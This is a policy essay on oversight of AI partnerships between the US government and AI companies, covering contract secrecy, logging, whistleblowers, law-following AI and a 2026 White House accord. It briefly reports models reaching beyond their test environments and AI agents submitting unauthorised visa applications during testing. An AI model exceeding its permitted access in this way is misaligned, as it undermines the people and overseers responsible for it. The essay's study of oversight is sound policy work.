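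California requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model, which no state could demand of a federal laboratory. However, the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so a company that works for the government may no longer have to inform the public.

Many technology companies publish reports on how often governments demand their users' data. After the Snowden leaks in 2013, several of them asked the secret surveillance court for permission to include national security orders, and in 2014 they won the right to publish the numbers in rough ranges. But the reports contain little about the companies' sales to governments.

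The strongest evidence for the defenders is Anthropic's lawsuit, which put the emails between Dario Amodei and the Pentagon, the deadline Hegseth set and the department's risk memorandum into a public court record. The news site SpaceWar reported during the dispute that Claude was the only frontier model then running on the Pentagon's classified systems, which shows how dependent the department had become. If the Pentagon had built Claude itself, the public would probably have learned of a disagreement about surveilling Americans only if an official had leaked it or resigned in protest.

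But this kind of openness depends on the dispute continuing. If the two sides had signed the contract that the Pentagon's negotiator thought was close in early March, the emails would have stayed private and the classified terms might never have come out. Outsiders should worry most about a partnership whose members have stopped disagreeing, and that partnership is also the least likely to produce a lawsuit.

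| Way of finding out | Government programme | Company alone | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records request | Reaches agency records, apart from classified and other exempt material | Does not apply | Reaches the agency's copies, apart from those the company keeps confidential; misses what only the company holds |
| Lawsuit over an injury | Government immunity stops most claims about combat | Ordinary liability, with exchange of documents | Contractor defence if the government specified the design; state secrets may end the case |
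| Constitutional challenge | Possible, if a victim can prove what happened | Usually impossible | Possible, if a victim can also prove that the state was behind it |
| Public quarrel | Rare | Does not arise with the state as a customer | Likely to reveal a great deal, while it lasts |

### Whether the company or Congress can watch

A company that has promised to limit what the government does with its model needs to know how the government is using it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that companies are badly placed to find out, partly because contracts often require "zero data retention", which bars the company from keeping the customer's prompts or the model's answers.

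A company that deletes its users' requests can still screen each one as it arrives, which may stop someone who asks for help with a nerve agent. Screening is much worse at detecting surveillance, because an analyst who wants profiles of a thousand protesters can ask a thousand routine questions about addresses, employers and travel, none of which looks alarming alone. Investigators find that kind of misuse by looking back over many requests, which they cannot do if the company has deleted them.

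The military has a good reason to insist on deletion, since a foreign spy could use a company's archive of military prompts to learn what American forces were planning. But deletion also prevents the company from checking whether the military is keeping its promises. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude had been used in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, he said he did not know. OpenAI should be able to see more because it runs its model itself. The section that the government blacked out probably determines whether OpenAI may keep any records or report what it sees to anyone outside the Pentagon.

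Forethought thinks legislatures often lack both the access and the capacity to fill this gap. *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) explains that the Act's exemptions do not authorise agencies to withhold anything from Congress. But the executive branch applies this to each house and its committees and generally not to individual members, whose requests get roughly the same treatment as the public's. At least one federal appeals court disagrees. Under the executive branch's reading, an opposition senator who wanted to read the OpenAI contract had hardly more right to it than a reporter did for most of 2026.

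That changes in January, when Democrats will chair the committees and can issue subpoenas. Officials can still delay. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 but did not hear his testimony until June 2021. Congress also has limited capacity. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and many legislators have no aide cleared to read the most secret material. A committee that got the prompts from a military AI system would need its own experts, and probably its own AI tools, to find anything in them.

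Civilian rules for military AI would give a legislative committee a standard for checking compliance. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, judges that President Biden's rules on managing AI risk were already inadequate and may become weaker under President Trump.

### When the people who could refuse are gone

Insiders have often revealed what no court or committee had discovered, as they did with warrantless wiretapping after 2001. In this respect a partnership is easier to see into than a state project, because two workforces know about it and the company's employees can find another job more easily than government employees can.

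The law protects such people only in part. The U.S. Code (2010) already barred reprisals against defence contractors' employees for telling officials, such as an inspector general or a member of Congress, about serious waste, lawbreaking or danger to the public. The provision does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. Congress wrote it for contractors and grantees, so it is unclear whether it protects an engineer whose company works under an "other transaction". Forethought wants the law to do more to let people in national security jobs talk to Congress.

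Insiders can also refuse to cooperate. In March 2004 James Comey, then the acting attorney general, would not certify part of the wiretapping programme as lawful, and President Bush changed the programme after Comey and the head of the FBI prepared to resign. The public learned of this three years later. Forethought gives the example of South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament. Some commanders refused orders, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something much worse. A deputy director of the intelligence service said he had ignored an instruction to help arrest politicians, and he told legislators about it within days.

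If AI systems do these people's work, much of this resistance disappears. Suppose an unlawful order needs twenty people to carry it out, and each independently has a one in ten chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 percent. If AI does the work of nineteen of them and never refuses, the chance falls to 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and one refusal does not always stop an order. The real loss may be larger, because a leader who needs only one person can choose a loyal one. Fewer people would also know enough to leak.

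Forethought adds that leaders no longer face the friction of a large bureaucracy. Officials who are slow, or who ask for instructions in writing, give others time to object.

The main reply is that an AI system can be built to refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people who fear the consequences. Forethought supports research on "law-following AI", which would follow the law rather than just its instructions. Such a system would have no livelihood to lose, and every copy would refuse the same unlawful order at once. The US government already requires the AI it buys to be truthful and politically neutral, so it can clearly set rules for how government models behave.

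I think this is a good idea, but it can't replace human refusal by itself, because someone has to tell the system what the law is. Justice Department lawyers had approved the wiretapping, so a system that deferred to official legal advice would have carried it out. A system that overruled official advice would in practice give its developers a say over an elected government, which is Ben Thompson's complaint about Anthropic. Forethought itself says it is unsettled which laws such a system should follow and how it should judge that an action would probably break one.

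The system also gets most of its information from its users. A soldier outside the parliament in Seoul could see whom he was facing, while an AI system planning arrests might have only a list of names and a false explanation. If one model does the work of twenty people, one judgment replaces twenty, so a deception that works on one copy will probably work on the rest.

The most immediate obstacle is that the government, as the customer, may not want a system that refuses illegal orders. The Pentagon's request for minimal refusals suggests this, and since the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, a company that voluntarily built its system to obey the law would take a commercial risk. That risk would be much smaller if Congress required the refusals.

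Forethought points out that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they work through problems in writing and leave records that other AI systems can search. It proposes that the government log all its use of AI and treat the logs as federal records, which agencies must preserve. Journalists have already obtained such records in Britain, where New Scientist got a minister's ChatGPT prompts in 2025 through a freedom of information request.

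A military log would usually be classified, so its readers would be inspectors general, judges and committees. President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. A log can still deter unlawful orders, because an official cannot be sure who will control those offices in five years. But an insider's leak informs the public immediately, while a log stays unread until someone with authority decides to open it.

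### What would settle it

Researchers could most directly test whether partnership adds secrecy by counting the redactions in the AI contracts under each exemption. When someone sues for records, the court usually makes the agency list each passage it withheld and the exemption it used. If most of the withheld text is confidential business information, the partnership has kept secret what a government project would have had to disclose, but if nearly all of it is classified, a government project would have withheld it too. The Intercept's case could produce the first such list, as well as the final version of the disputed clause.

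To settle whether suppliers can monitor military use of their AI, a congressional committee could publish whether each one may keep records of that use, for how long, and whom it may tell if it finds a violation. This would not reveal any operation. If most suppliers may keep no records, only the military can check whether the companies' published limits are being followed.

Measuring how much human refusal protects people is harder, but the armed forces could try it in an exercise. They would give staff officers and the government's own version of a model the same orders, some plainly unlawful and others unlawful but disguised as routine work. This would show whether the model refuses as often as the officers do, and whether it misses disguised orders that an experienced person would question. They would need to repeat the exercise for each new version, because retraining can change how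 often a model refuses.

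## Terms that would keep the two sides independent

Forethought expects officials to design any government-led AI project in response to a crisis, using whatever plan already exists, so it wants a good plan written beforehand. Its outline includes a governing board with several kinds of members, oversight that works even if the project is classified, outside audits, an expiry date, and guarantees of access so that no single company controls all the technology.

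Nine terms would address most of the failures in the nuclear, surveillance and AI cases. Some come from Forethought or from Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a centralized project, and the others adapt older rules for contractors, accountants, whistleblowers and rescued companies. Most would also suit a lighter partnership, such as a usage contract.

### Use limits, suppliers and retaliation

Congress should set the limits on what the government may do with AI. Anthropic's two limits lasted only as long as the Department of War tolerated them, and the department can replace its own directive on autonomous weapons at any time. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a June memorandum that requires the secretary of war to update that directive and requires an annual review of key guidance.

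Forethought would put the limits into the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway. The bills could cap how much autonomous force one person may command, require several people to authorise its use, confine weapons to a set area, and close the gap that lets agencies buy Americans' personal data. Congress used a defence bill this way in 2015, when it restricted interrogators to the methods in an Army manual, years after secret legal opinions had approved harsher ones. An AI statute should also say that a supplier who enforces its limits is not "manipulating" the product. Otherwise, the D.C. Circuit's reading would still let the department exclude that supplier.

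Officials would evade such a law mainly by interpreting its terms broadly. After 2001 the government persuaded the secret surveillance court that records of nearly every American phone call were "relevant" to terrorism investigations, and the public learned of this only in 2013. The law should therefore require officials to give congressional committees every legal opinion that interprets its limits.

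Agencies should also have at least two suppliers for each critical system, because a government with only one becomes dependent on it, as NASA was on SpaceX's Dragon. The suppliers should be able to take over from each other, and the agency should move some real work between them every year to prove it. The Air Force did something similar in 1984, when it split its fighter engine orders between Pratt & Whitney and General Electric. The easiest way to evade this requirement is to name a second supplier that exists only on paper, or that runs on the same cloud provider's computers as its competitor. Agencies also drop second suppliers to save money, as the Pentagon did in 2011 with an alternative engine for the F-35.

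Adding suppliers weakens each company's refusal, so this term can backfire by itself. In the earlier model, shared control helps only when the state's chance of overriding the company (*q*) and the company's chance of overriding the state (*r*) total less than 1. Suppose a second supplier cuts *r* from 0.3 to 0.1 but raises *q* from 0.8 to 1. The sum stays at 1.1, and the state gains control without making abuse any less likely. A statutory limit corrects this because it binds every supplier, so a competitor cannot lawfully do what the first company refused.

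A ban on retaliation would let a department that dislikes a company's terms buy elsewhere, but would stop the government from using unrelated powers against the company, as it did when it extended its dispute with Anthropic to civilian agencies. For a year after a company's refusal, any agency that excluded the company, investigated it or denied it a licence would have to show by clear evidence that it would have done the same without the refusal. American law already places that burden on agencies accused of punishing whistleblowers. The official who negotiated the contract should have no part in any of these decisions.

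The bar should apply to companies too, so that a supplier in dispute over one contract cannot cut off another service, as Elon Musk threatened to do with Dragon. The June memorandum takes a similar approach to AI, directing agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify a system that American forces depend on. If Congress does not also restrain the government, companies will lose their strongest means of protest while officials keep all their means of pressure.

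A threatening phone call would still be hard to prove, and a court would have no decision to review if a licence were delayed without explanation. Requiring licence decisions by a deadline, with written reasons, would make a delay easier to challenge.

### Money and careers

Contractors are already banned from lobbying with public money, but Sandia's operator did it for years. A contract with an AI company should give officials the kind of access to company files that exposed Sandia's lobbying, at least for everything the company charges to the government. The penalty for breaking the ban should include losing the contract extension, because Lockheed's extension was worth far more to it than the settlement.

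The ban on lobbying with federal money would do little to restrain an AI company, which can lobby with money from its other customers. Federal law also forbids contractors to contribute to federal election campaigns, but their executives can give unlimited amounts of their own money to super PACs, as OpenAI's president did. Requiring companies to disclose what they asked officials for would probably help more, since they now report only the subjects they lobbied on.

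Cooling-off periods would address the conflict of interest that arises when officials hope to work for a company they supervise. Since 2002, US law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the past year. A similar rule could stop government testers from joining a company within a year of testing its models. Few people would take the job on those terms unless the government paid them for that year. If 20 testers left annually and each received $250,000, this would cost $5 million a year, less than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together reported spending on lobbying in a single quarter.

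A tester could get around the rule by joining a consultancy that works for the company, so the rule should also cover paid advice. It would not help with people who work for the government and a company at the same time, such as the technology executives in the Army Reserve. They should not advise an agency that buys from their employer, even though the Army would lose some useful advice.

If the government takes shares in AI companies, as it did with Intel and as OpenAI has offered, an independent fund should hold them. After the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, three trustees held and voted the government's stake of almost 80 percent, while the Treasury received the financial benefit. An AI fund should also sell the shares on a fixed schedule and invest the money elsewhere. A president could undermine the fund's independence by choosing loyal trustees, so they should serve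 long, staggered terms, and the law should forbid officials from instructing them.

### What outsiders can read

Reporters had to sue to read much of OpenAI's Pentagon contract. A publication clause would require the agency to post each signed contract within, say, 30 days. The agency could redact a passage only if a named official certified that releasing it would harm national security. The company would agree not to claim that use limits, monitoring rights or prices were confidential business information.

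The partners could still hide a promise in a side letter. The United Nations Charter addresses the same problem with treaties by barring countries from relying on an unregistered treaty before any UN body. A partnership contract could likewise provide that a clause has no force until the agency has published it or, if it is classified, shown it to the congressional committees. That would also prevent confusion like the one over OpenAI's "Mission Models" clause, because only one text would count.

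Logs of government AI use would preserve a record even though the rules require suppliers to delete military prompts. The government could store the logs on its own classified network, so that spies could not get them by raiding a company's archive. Forethought also wants software that automatically flags suspicious activity to an oversight body, perhaps a congressional committee or something like the surveillance court, and more capacity for GAO to audit AI in national security. GAO may be a safer choice than the inspectors general to review the logs, because the president can dismiss inspectors general but not the head of GAO.

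Someone might delete log entries before an audit. If the agency sent GAO a cryptographic fingerprint of the log every day (a short code that changes if anyone alters the log), auditors could detect the deletion without GAO storing any secrets. Officials could also use a system that keeps no log, so the contract should require software that will not run the model unless logging is on.

Staff will often notice a problem before an auditor does. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a dangerous ability on a set list, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) grows by a fixed amount. In the companies' 2025 frameworks, that amount ranged from a doubling at OpenAI to a sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. She would set the reporting thresholds well below the pause thresholds.

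For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a 1959 system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. She also wants a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, with a surrogate arguing each case so that the person who raised it can stay anonymous. Under her proposal, whistleblower law, which now refers to a "substantial and specific danger", would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

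Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the project's board, chosen executive officials, and the internal audit and risk teams. That works well when the model itself is the danger, but most of these recipients work for the project's leaders, who might be misusing it. A congressional committee should therefore receive the reports too.

### Ending the arrangement

Sandia's operator stayed on partly because the government had not organised a competition in time. A contract with an expiry date should therefore also set an earlier deadline for inviting other bids, and it should not allow an extension just because officials missed that deadline.

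A partnership should expire unless Congress or the agency publicly decides to renew it. The law behind the bulk collection of phone records was due to lapse in June 2015 unless Congress renewed it, and legislators used that deadline to end the programme. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, by contrast, an emergency could continue without a vote in Congress. The Act required both houses to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but for four decades they mostly ignored this requirement.

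The government also needs a way to carry on without the company. Britain owned its warhead factory and could take it back, but an agency that rents access to a model owns nothing it could take back. An independent custodian could hold a copy of the model's weights, as custodians often do with the source code of business software, and release it to the government if the company went bankrupt or abandoned a critical system.

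This protection could easily take away the company's power to refuse, because officials who had the weights could remove the model's limits themselves. A judge should therefore have to approve the release, and the statutory limits should apply to whoever runs the copy. Officials might declare an emergency and seize the copy, but splitting the decryption key between the custodian and the court would make that harder.

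### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the broadest set of terms yet between the US government and the leading AI companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee make sure managers fix any problems. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties and that no agency supervises compliance.

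Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he now calls "super intelligence". Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, this started the 120 days the task force has to settle how the government should handle the technology, so its report is due around 12 February 2027.

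Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times, relying on press accounts of the charter, names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Department of War, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Pete Hegseth, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

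The table compares the nine terms with what the public knew about both arrangements in early December.

| Term | White House accord | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Use limits in statute | No limits on government use | Discussed no new laws at its first meeting |
| Several suppliers | Six companies signed, with no rule for critical systems | No known plan |
| Bar on retaliation | None | None, and Michael designs the incident reporting |
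| No lobbying with public money | Left to existing law | Left to existing law |
| Cooling-off periods | None, even for auditors | None known |
| Independent share fund | None | None known |
| Published terms | Accord public; no duty to publish audits | Charter known mainly from the press |
| Logs open to outsiders | Reports go to company directors | Companies would report incidents to the executive |
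| Expiry and taking back | No end date | Report due in February 2027 |

The accord does badly partly because it addresses a different problem. Three signatories had disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments, so all the duties fall on companies, and none restricts what the government may do with a model.

Even as a check on companies, the accord depends on auditors, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that it does not specify who is qualified to assess the controls, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accounting industry had the same problem. After the Enron scandal, Congress in 2002 barred auditors from selling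 many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors.

Officials and the companies set the first deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December but need not have minimum standards for their controls until 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before they have a minimum standard to check against. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by the end of January.

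The accord may be slightly more enforceable than it looks. A company may be deceiving customers if it tells them an independent auditor checks its models when none does, and the FTC can sue over deception. But Ferguson would have to bring the case, and he helps lead the task force responsible for the accord.

Some companies are going further voluntarily. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI will allow some form of embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company) and that Dario Amodei has published a five-part plan for legislation. An embedded evaluator can see much more than an auditor who reads reports, but the company can end a voluntary arrangement.

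### Who receives the bad news

The Super Intelligence Force conflicts with the bar on retaliation most clearly in Michael's role. He is to build the system through which companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, so companies will be reporting embarrassing incidents to the official who wrote the case for blacklisting Anthropic.

AI companies are already under pressure to report incidents. Between May and August, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, according to MeriTalk (2026). The task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports. Clayton said on 17 October that the force was considering mandatory reporting, and told a television interviewer, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

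A legal duty to report would improve on the accord, but the reports should go to a body that does not buy from the companies or punish them. In American aviation, pilots have reported safety incidents to NASA since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine them, has agreed not to use most of those reports against them. CAISI could fill NASA's role for AI, provided it sent copies of the reports to Congress.

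The Justice Department created a related risk when it announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. This body is the department's main contact with Clayton's task force. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that it can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation, and before they bring charges or settle. These notices stop two offices from pursuing the same case, but they also give the officials who bargain with AI companies a possible route to the people who decide whether to prosecute those companies. Nobody has shown that anyone has used them that way. A written record of every conversation about a particular company, open to the judiciary committees, would discourage officials from trying.

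The membership would also fail a strict cooling-off test, because Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, until he joined the government in July 2025. None of the publicly named members is a legislator, a judge or an inspector general.

### Slow laws and foreign rivals

Democrats in Congress object that a task force cannot replace enforceable law. Representative Lori Trahan complained that this one lacks a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it was a public-relations exercise, Hindustan Times reports. History supports their objection, since neither Biden's reporting rules nor CAISI's first testing agreements survived the change of president intact. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes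 the accord itself as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Supporters of the voluntary approach reply that law moves too slowly. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue, along the lines of the risk management that the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) use. The National Law Review argues more specifically that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete. That is a good reason not to write test procedures into a statute, but it hardly applies to the nine terms, which mostly concern who may punish whom, who may read what and when a contract ends. A rule against punishing a supplier for refusing, for example, would work equally well for any future model.

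*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set its own standards through a self-regulatory organisation. He once chaired the SEC, which oversees the best-known American example, the organisation that polices stockbrokers. That organisation works under a statute, and the SEC has to approve most of its rules. Without similar supervision, the AI companies would be writing rules for themselves and their smaller competitors.

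Legislation can also favour the companies. In June, while Washington was still looking for a federal framework, OpenAI published its own blueprint for one. It appeared alongside a draft bill from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. State laws mostly regulate developers, so copying them into federal law would do little to regulate the government's own use of AI.

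The new Congress may be more interested in that subject. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities will investigate AI companies' dealings with the administration. The companies will face a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. Either could hurt them, so they have an unusually good reason to accept rules that restrain both. Trump could veto a separate bill containing such rules, but he would find them harder to reject as a few clauses in the annual defence bill.

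The objection about foreign rivals is the hardest to dismiss. Forethought concedes that some of its rules may slow the government's adoption of AI, and that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition. It therefore prefers safeguards that reduce capability very little. Most of the nine terms meet that standard. Publishing a contract's use limits, keeping officials away from former employers and putting shares in a trust would not delay any training runs. A second supplier costs money, but it also protects the military if one company fails or a foreign state sabotages it.

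A cap on how much autonomous force one person may command could put the military at a greater disadvantage, because enemy commanders might have no such cap. Congress could reduce that disadvantage by setting the strictest limits inside the United States, where the main danger is a leader using the weapons against citizens, and looser limits abroad. The law would then need to require a technical barrier that keeps weapons with the looser limits from operating at home. Outside engineers would have to test the barrier, since a president planning a coup would want to remove it.
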